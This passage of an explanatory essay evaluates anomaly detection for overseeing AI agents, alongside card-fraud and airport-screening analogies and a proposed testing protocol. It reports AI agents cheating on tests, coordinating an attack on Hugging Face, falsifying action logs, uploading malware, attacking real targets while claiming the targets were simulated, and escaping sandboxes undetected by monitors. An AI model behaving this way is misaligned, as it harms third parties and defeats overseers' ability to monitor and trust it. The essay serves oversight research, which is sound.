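Comparing an agent with its peers works only if most of the peers behave well. In a test of hacking skill that OpenAI began on July 8, 2026, most did not. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on site at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI meant to keep the test's tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another, but some had accidentally received impossible tasks and discovered other agents while looking for ways to cheat.

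About 1,200 agents eventually used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. When the attack accelerated on July 11, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined.

Wijk and colleagues did not test an anomaly detector, but their counts suggest how one would have performed. If its baseline had been the agents active on the board that day, it would have flagged the agents that stayed out of the attack. With −log *p* as the anomaly score, joining the attack would have scored about 0.1 at most, and staying out at least 2.3.

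A wider baseline would have given a different result. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total, and joining the attack would have scored 3.4 or more. Records of earlier tests might also have made the attackers stand out, if nothing similar had happened in those tests. The attack became the majority behavior only among agents on the message board, but a monitor that groups agents by whom they communicate with would have used that group as its baseline. Google's Facade detector, which discards unusual events when several similar employees cause them at once, would have a similar weakness if an operator applied the same filter to agents.

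Agents that run on the same model are also more likely than people to make mistakes together. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of misjudging a situation. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong in one case in 10 billion, but if they are copies that always respond the same way, all ten will be wrong in one case in ten. The OpenAI agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, so identical training can't fully explain their behavior. They also gave each other assignments and pressed others to help.

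A fixed rule would have caught the problem earlier than any baseline, because OpenAI had meant the agents to have no contact and the first message between two of them was already a violation. The written reasoning was also useful evidence, since agents recognized in it that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The record of actions was slightly less dependable because some agents had found ways to make it show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

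### Why labeled cases are scarce

Measuring a detector's errors requires knowing which cases are real threats. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector for AI, because they can rarely label a model's behavior as deceptive or honest with confidence. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, since the model may have made a mistake or been playing a role that the prompt suggested.

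In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. On July 30, Anthropic reported that the models in these incidents seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

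The company changed its view after replaying the incident from different points with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers might have labeled the incident an honest mistake in July but would probably label it recklessness after the replays.

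The same model tried to attack real people during a separate test at AISI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor source of labels for its intent, at least in these situations.

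Researchers can create labeled cases by training models to misbehave, as Johnston and colleagues did. But a detector that works on one artificial fault may not work on another. Johnston and colleagues adapted a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, from earlier work on detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave deceptively on cue. They trained it on common misconceptions and true statements. On Mistral, it separated the two kinds of case only 64% of the time and was substantially less accurate than the original probe was on sleeper agents.

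Staged misbehavior also has the same weakness as laboratory studies of lying, which test students told to lie rather than terrorists. A model trained to follow a faulty rule for Bob is different from an agent that has learned by itself to cheat. Still, the artificial cases can show that a detector is bad. If it misses a simple fault its testers planted, there is no reason to trust it to catch subtler ones.

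### Baselines recorded in tests

Before release, a developer can record a model's baseline behavior only in tests, and that baseline will mislead if the model behaves differently in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, internal evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changes, or in which direction. Without knowing the size and direction of the change, a developer cannot correct the baseline.

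Suppose an agent asks for permission before deleting files in 99% of tests but in only 80% of real sessions. A detector trained on the tests would flag a deletion without permission in one real session in five. Those alerts might be justified, but the operator would be tempted to retrain the detector on real sessions to get fewer of them. The detector would then treat deleting without asking as fairly normal. Real use also differs from tests in harmless ways, since customers write vaguer requests and connect the agent to software that the testers never tried.

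AISI's December 2026 findings make written reasoning a less stable baseline as well. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit among the models tested was about six minutes. A short, unremarkable piece of reasoning may therefore accompany much harder work than it used to. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

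In another test, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that watching actions works best when the misconduct takes many visible steps.

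*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Its findings are mostly about whether a monitor can catch bad behavior at all, rather than anomaly detection in particular. But an anomaly detector works from the same records, so it will have the same gaps.

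### How many alerts the monitors raise

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work for further incidents. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which consisted of seven runs, and no others as serious.

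If we count only those runs as threats, the filter's false positive rate was about 1.9%, and it flagged roughly 1.3 million transcripts for each threat. That was reasonable for a first filter, because software read the flagged transcripts next and nobody had to stop an agent or question a person. The filter searched for one specific condition, so 1.9% is not a false positive rate for anomaly detection. A detector that flagged everything unusual among 481 million varied transcripts could easily have produced more alerts.

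The filter's misses are harder to count. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the gap while collecting records for METR.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have stopped the three main incidents. The classifiers for one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those that detect dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, accepted the model's written argument that everything was simulated. These detection rates come from three cases and mean little without a false positive rate, since a monitor that blocked every command would also have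 stopped all three incidents.

The harm from a false alarm depends on when the monitor acts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitors that review transcripts afterward from those that block actions. A false alarm in later review takes up reading time, while one from a blocking monitor interrupts somebody's work. A developer may therefore accept a false positive rate for later review that would make a blocking monitor unusable.

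AISI had to make the same compromise with a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI presents its counts as lower bounds, so they don't show how common cheating really is. But unlike the TSA with its behavior checklist, AISI could check its monitor against known examples of what it was looking for.

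### What overseers can do that airport screeners could not

An overseer can restart an AI system from the same point, change one fact and see whether its behavior changes, which a checkpoint screener cannot do with a passenger. In Anthropic's replays, an earlier model called Claude Opus 4.7 proceeded with its attack much less often when the company added clues that the attack was unauthorized. This suggests that the model responded to a lack of permission when clues pointed to it, but failed to consider permission on its own.

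The overseer can also look inside the system, though so far this has provided supporting evidence more than proof. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 only weakly suggested that some of the model's statements might not match its internal state. One clear advantage over reading a face is that researchers can record all of a network's activity and reanalyze it later with a better method. But the signs are ambiguous in both cases, since a pattern of activity may accompany deception, surprise or an unfamiliar task, much as a trembling hand may accompany guilt or a fear of flying.

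Known cases are also easier to arrange with AI systems than with airport passengers. A developer can train a model to break a rule and count how often a detector flags it, then run thousands of harmless tasks to measure the false positive rate. The TSA could not run a trial with real terrorists, and its officers recorded what they had seen only after they knew the result of the search.

Replays and planted cases are less reliable when the system may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The lower figure could mean that the newer models are safer, but it is unclear what they would do if the systems were real. Järviniemi and colleagues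 recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This lets evaluators record harmful behavior without first determining whether the model believed the situation was real.

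## When deviation helps and how to test a detector

A bank looking for stolen payment cards doesn't have to work out anyone's intent, because it only has to find out whether the cardholder made a purchase. Its software flags purchases that don't fit the card's history. Deviation is a useful signal there because card fraud comes close to meeting four conditions:

1. Normal behavior is narrow and stable, so few harmless cases depart from it.
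2. The threat has to break the pattern to succeed.
3. Someone can confirm or clear an alert quickly and reliably.
4. The response is cheap and easy to undo.

The first two conditions make an alert better evidence of a threat. The other two limit the harm when it is wrong.

### Card fraud and airport observation

Suppose a woman uses her card mainly for groceries and gas near her home, and a thief uses the card number to buy three phones in another city. He wants goods he can resell, and he has to hurry because she may cancel the card. The bank blocks the purchase and texts her to ask whether she made it. If she had, she would reply and try again.

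Precision can still be low. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software flags 60% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million payments, it flags 600 fraudulent payments and 4,995 honest ones, a precision of 11%. If each of the honest customers flagged takes ten seconds to answer the text, they lose about 14 hours in all. Searching 4,995 airline passengers for 13 minutes each, the average under the TSA's checklist, would take about 1,080 hours.

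The bank also finds out about many of its misses, because cardholders dispute charges they didn't make. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists this kind of knowledge among the advantages companies have over counterterrorism agencies, since it lets them check and improve their methods. Fraud software can learn from confirmed cases which departures thieves make, so it can estimate both halves of the likelihood ratio. Its success is therefore better evidence for learning from known fraud than for flagging whatever is unusual.

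Card fraud doesn't meet the conditions perfectly. A thief who buys groceries may not stand out, and the cardholder may overlook small charges on her statement. A false alarm is also expensive for a traveler whose only card stops working at a hotel desk at midnight. Airport observation does much worse:

| Condition | Card fraud | Airport observation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, stable normal behavior | Often: months of purchases on one card | No: strangers who may be late, ill or afraid of flying |
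| Threat must break the pattern | Often: the thief wants resalable goods fast | No: an attacker can stand in line like anyone else |
| Quick, reliable confirmation | Yes: the cardholder knows | Partly: a search can find a weapon but not a plan |
| Cheap, reversible response | Usually: a text or a temporary block | No: a search, police questions or a missed flight |

The committee called preventing terrorist attacks "vastly more difficult" than the problems companies solve this way, and considered automatic identification of terrorists infeasible. Without a clear description of a threatening pattern, software would flag far more harmless activity than plots, and the false leads would exhaust the investigators. The committee was more hopeful about searching for patterns from past attacks. Even if such searches catch only imitators, they push terrorists toward methods they haven't tried.

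Rarity alone doesn't make a threat hard to find. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* points out that a needle in a box of black granules may be easier to find than a bamboo knitting needle among bamboo shoots. Phone purchases on a stolen card are closer to the first case, and an attacker waiting quietly in line is closer to the second.

Some field evidence supports watching people's behavior at airports. *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience* (Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi, 2025) describes a Spanish study that Feijoo-Fernández led. Police listed 13 behaviors they had seen before crimes at a major airport, then tested the list there. People with unusual patterns of movement or communication were more likely to have links to illegal activity, but physical signs of arousal made no significant difference.

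This result is plausible because some crimes affect how a person moves. A bag thief, for example, has to look for unattended luggage and watch its owner. But the study counted illegal activity of any kind, and the researchers could not rule out undetected offenses among the people they classified as harmless. The Spanish study also did not confirm an earlier Swiss finding that offenders handled objects less than other people did. The evidence supports more research on movement, and it counts against using the signs of fear that made up much of the TSA's list.

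### What the alternatives measure

Where deviation is a poor signal, an operator can often measure something closer to the harm:

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical search | Whether someone has a weapon | Attacks that need no weapon, and hidden items |
| Signature | Whether a listed act occurred | Acts nobody has listed |
| Limit on an account | Nothing: it blocks the act | Harm within the limit |
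| Random check | How common a problem is among everyone | Most threats, because it covers few people |
| Interview | Whether a person's story holds up | Attackers who tell the truth |

A search looks for the means to do harm, which the National Research Council distinguished from intent. The council considered judgments about intent much more subjective, and more invasive because they tend to rest on whom people know and what they read. Searchers can also misread X-ray images when they look for metal weapons and explosives at the same time, according to the University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons* (2015). But an inspector can open the bag to find out what is in it.

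Limits on what an account can do work without any judgment about the user. If a coding agent has no permission to delete a company's live system, it can't do so by mistake or on purpose. It also can't do so when somebody has a good reason to ask, so an administrator has to handle exceptions. A limit of 200 customer files a day would still let a thief take 200, but it would cap the daily loss and give other checks time to detect the theft.

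An attacker can't lower his chance of being selected for a random check by acting normally, as he can with any behavioral detector. But that chance is small. If officers search a random 1% of passengers, a lone attacker has a 99% chance of avoiding a search, and a group of ten has about a 90% chance that none of them is searched.

### Interviews that test a story

Interviews are the alternative closest to what the behavior detection officers did, and one interview method has performed far better than watching for suspicious signs. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested it in a randomized trial. Bower reports in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* that they randomly chose 79 of 162 security agents from seven major European airports for two weeks of training, which all but two passed. The other 83 kept asking scripted questions while looking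 for nervousness and other such signs.

The new method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, starts with a friendly chat that shows the agent how the passenger normally talks. The agent then asks open questions that commit the passenger to a story, and follows up by asking about something a truthful person should know but a liar may not have prepared. Someone who claims to have studied at Oxford, for instance, should be able to explain how to get from the train station to the university. After up to three rounds, the agent clears the passenger or selects them for further screening.

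Volunteers posing as passengers each received about $95 to present a false background, and double that if they fooled an agent. They had a week to research and rehearse their stories. Agents met only about one volunteer for every 1,000 real passengers, so they could not expect any given passenger to be lying. Agents using the new method caught 66% of the volunteers, while those using the standard method caught less than 5%. Both groups of agents flagged less than 1% of real passengers.

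In *Aviation security by consent*, Dando and Ormerod (2020) analyzed 120 interviews with real passengers at Heathrow, conducted using either a new or an old method. Interviews averaged about three minutes under both methods, but the new one produced much more evidence. Passengers said about 203 words in response to about 10 questions, compared with about 26 words in response to about 27 questions under the old method. They also enjoyed the new interview more and found it no less acceptable.

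Published accounts of the trial disagree on its size and dates. Bower and the 2020 paper give a total of 204 mock passengers, while slides that Ormerod and Dando presented in 2015 give 200 for each method. Bower reports that agents using the standard method stopped 10. If that was less than 5%, the standard group alone had more than 200 people, which fits the slides better. The slides date the results to January and June 2012, whereas Bower dates the interviews to 2013.

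The difference between 66% and 5% is too large for these discrepancies to explain, but it doesn't show that the interview finds attackers. The volunteers were lying about who they were, which an attacker may not have to do. Mark Frank, the deception researcher who had observed SPOT, objected that the volunteers faced no danger of arrest or disgrace. He added that sound recordings can't show whether the volunteers gave nonverbal signs that agents missed. Because the method asks agents to notice changes in a passenger's behavior under questioning, the trial doesn't show how much of the method's success came from the answers alone.

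Even an excellent detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags when threats are rare. If agents flagged 0.5% of real passengers, the likelihood ratio would be 132. With one liar for every 1,000 real passengers, about 12% of flags would be correct. If one passenger in 10 million were an attacker and the method caught attackers as often as it caught liars, about one flag in 76,000 would be correct.

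The trial's designers sell the method through a company, and no independent replication seems to have been published. Research on similar interviews, which make lying harder by asking unexpected questions or encouraging people to say more, gives mixed support. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined earlier studies and reported 71% accuracy. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* reanalyzed its data and found a much smaller advantage over standard interviews, partly because the original analysis had relied on unreliable data and unusual control groups.

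*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) found that human observers were right 60% of the time with this approach, or 55% after a correction for bias. Observers who knew which cues to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. The airport agents had two weeks of training, so the 76% figure may be more relevant, although Mac Giolla and Luke warn of publication bias and large differences between studies. Interviews that test a story deserve an independent trial more than observation does, but one trial by their developers does not justify using them everywhere.

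### How often to search the same people

Even an accurate risk score can waste searches if an agency relies on it too heavily. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press considered a population with one dangerous person. Person *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of being that person, and each search picks person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. Screeners keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may search the same harmless traveler at every airport.

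If the dangerous person is *i*, finding him takes 1 ÷ *q*ᵢ searches on average. Averaged over everyone he might be, the expected number is:

expected searches = *p*₁ ÷ *q*₁ + *p*₂ ÷ *q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ÷ *q*ₙ

If screeners search people in proportion to risk, *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so every term is 1 and the total is *n*, the size of the population. Purely random searching sets every *q*ᵢ to 1 ÷ *n*, and the total is again *n*. Searching in proportion to risk is no better than random searching because screeners keep searching the same harmless people. The total is lowest when each *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, a traveler who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings.

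If one of 100 travelers is dangerous, and 10 of them are each nine times as likely to be that person as each of the other 90, there is a 50% chance that the dangerous person is among those 10.

| Rule | Searches if he is high-risk | Searches if he is low-risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |
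| Everyone once, highest risk first | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

The last row requires a list of everyone already cleared. Press ruled out such a list for ordinary screening, and it would help only if a person who was harmless last month is still harmless today.

The square-root rule also limits the damage from a bad score. If all 100 travelers are equally risky, random searching takes 100 searches on average, the square-root rule takes 112, and searching in proportion to the false score takes 164. An agency with an unvalidated score therefore has good reason to keep its searches close to random.

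Press extended the rule to searches that sometimes miss. If a search recognizes person *i* with probability *s*ᵢ, the best *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ ÷ *s*ᵢ. People who are harder to detect should therefore be searched more often. If a search is only a quarter as likely to succeed on one person as on another with the same *p*ᵢ, the first person should get twice as many searches.

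The rule applies to repeated searches for one fixed person and can mislead elsewhere. Concentrating on the most likely cases would have worked well in New York's weapon stops, because many people carry weapons and each stop is a new chance to find one. Police can also learn from earlier frisks who is likely to carry a weapon, but airports can't learn from past searches who is likely to be an attacker.

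### A test that could settle the question

An agency still has to test whether its score tracks risk. The National Research Council published criteria for evaluating such programs in 2008, while the TSA was expanding SPOT. It wanted programs to have a clear purpose, a scientific basis and field tests under realistic conditions, with successes replicated to rule out coincidence. It also asked for an acceptable rate of false positives, a way to correct them and annual reports to Congress. The council said that no agency or vendor should do all the testing of its own program, and that "it's better than doing nothing" was not a good enough reason to deploy one.

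These criteria can be turned into one test with seven parts:

1. **Outcomes fixed in advance.** The testers list what counts as success before they collect data. For an airport, that could be weapons and explosives but not old warrants.
2. **A random comparison group.** Chance alone decides who is in it, over the same hours and at the same checkpoints as the flagged group.
3. **Blind reviewers.** The people who search don't know why anyone was selected, which the government's study of SPOT failed to ensure. They search everyone equally thoroughly.
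4. **Agreement between raters.** Several officers score the same people separately.
5. **Error rates by group.** The testers compare how often the detector flags harmless members of different groups.
6. **Planted realistic cases.** Testers send in people or events that imitate a threat, without warning the operators.
7. **Publication.** The results come out whether or not they are favorable.

The size of the comparison depends on how rare the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about this many people:

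*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If one in 1,000 random passengers and one in 500 flagged passengers have a serious prohibited item, *n* is about 23,500. DHS searched almost exactly that many SPOT passengers and three times as many random ones, so its study was large enough to detect such a difference, and a better design would have improved it more than a bigger sample.

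Simple percentages can mislead in the agreement test. Two officers who each flag 1% of passengers at random will agree about 98% of them, because both pass nearly everyone. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here 98% agreement gives a kappa of about 0, and even 99% gives only about 0.5.

Planted cases need to be rare, or the test will overstate the detector's accuracy, because searchers miss more of what they seldom see. *You shall not pass* found this effect in identity checks even when 20% of the documents were mismatched. The trial of airport interviews kept planted cases suitably rare, with one mock passenger per 1,000. The National Research Council also suggested adding records of real terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, to large databases to see whether software finds them. It considered success on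 past attacks a minimum requirement, since the next attack may be different.

### What the test would cost

Ormerod and Dando put the cost of their trial at $500,000, which seems to be the only published price for a comparable test. The other figures below are rough estimates based on staff time at $60 per hour and a detector that flags 1% of harmless cases. The learned detector monitors employees' accounts.

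| Part | Human program | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fixed in advance | A few weeks of planning | The same |
| Random comparison group | 47,000 searches of 13 minutes: $611,000 | 47,000 log reviews of 5 minutes: $235,000 |
| Blind reviewers | Separate officers to select and to search | Software that hides the score and the reason |
| Agreement between raters | 20 officers score 500 half-minute clips: $5,000, plus filming | A second review of 4,700 cases: $23,500 |
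| Error rates by group | Observing 190,000 travelers: $25,000, plus a survey | Computing time, plus a survey |
| Planted cases | $500,000 | 15 employees for two weeks: $72,000 |
| Publication | Little money, some loss of secrecy | The same |

The figure of 190,000 assumes a group that makes up 5% of travelers. Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 members of that group, so a random sample would need about 190,000 travelers. The survey is the harder part, because people must be willing to disclose their ethnicity, religion or disability, and testers must keep the answers from the officers or software making the selections.

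Software gives the same score to the same record every time, so the agreement test matters more for the analysts who decide whether an alert was right than for the detector. Planted cases are also easier to create, particularly for AI systems, though a system that recognizes the test may behave differently. Blinding the analysts may be hard because they can often guess from the log itself why a case was flagged.

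The priced items cost about $1.1 million for the human program and $330,000 for the learned detector. Management, travel and delays could multiply these costs several times. But behavior detection at airports cost about $200 million a year, so $1.1 million is roughly two days of its budget. Officers would have searched the flagged half of the passengers anyway. Collecting that half at 49 airports would have taken about nine months at the 2011 and 2012 referral rate.

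The risk that published results could help attackers is a more serious objection to testing than the cost. But the European figures on air passengers show that an agency can publish error rates while keeping its criteria secret, and outside scientists with security clearances can check the rest, as the National Research Council recommended. The agency would also have to say beforehand what result would make it stop the program. Otherwise, if flagged passengers carried weapons no more often than randomly chosen ones and officers missed nearly all the planted cases, it could still claim that the program had been looking for something else.
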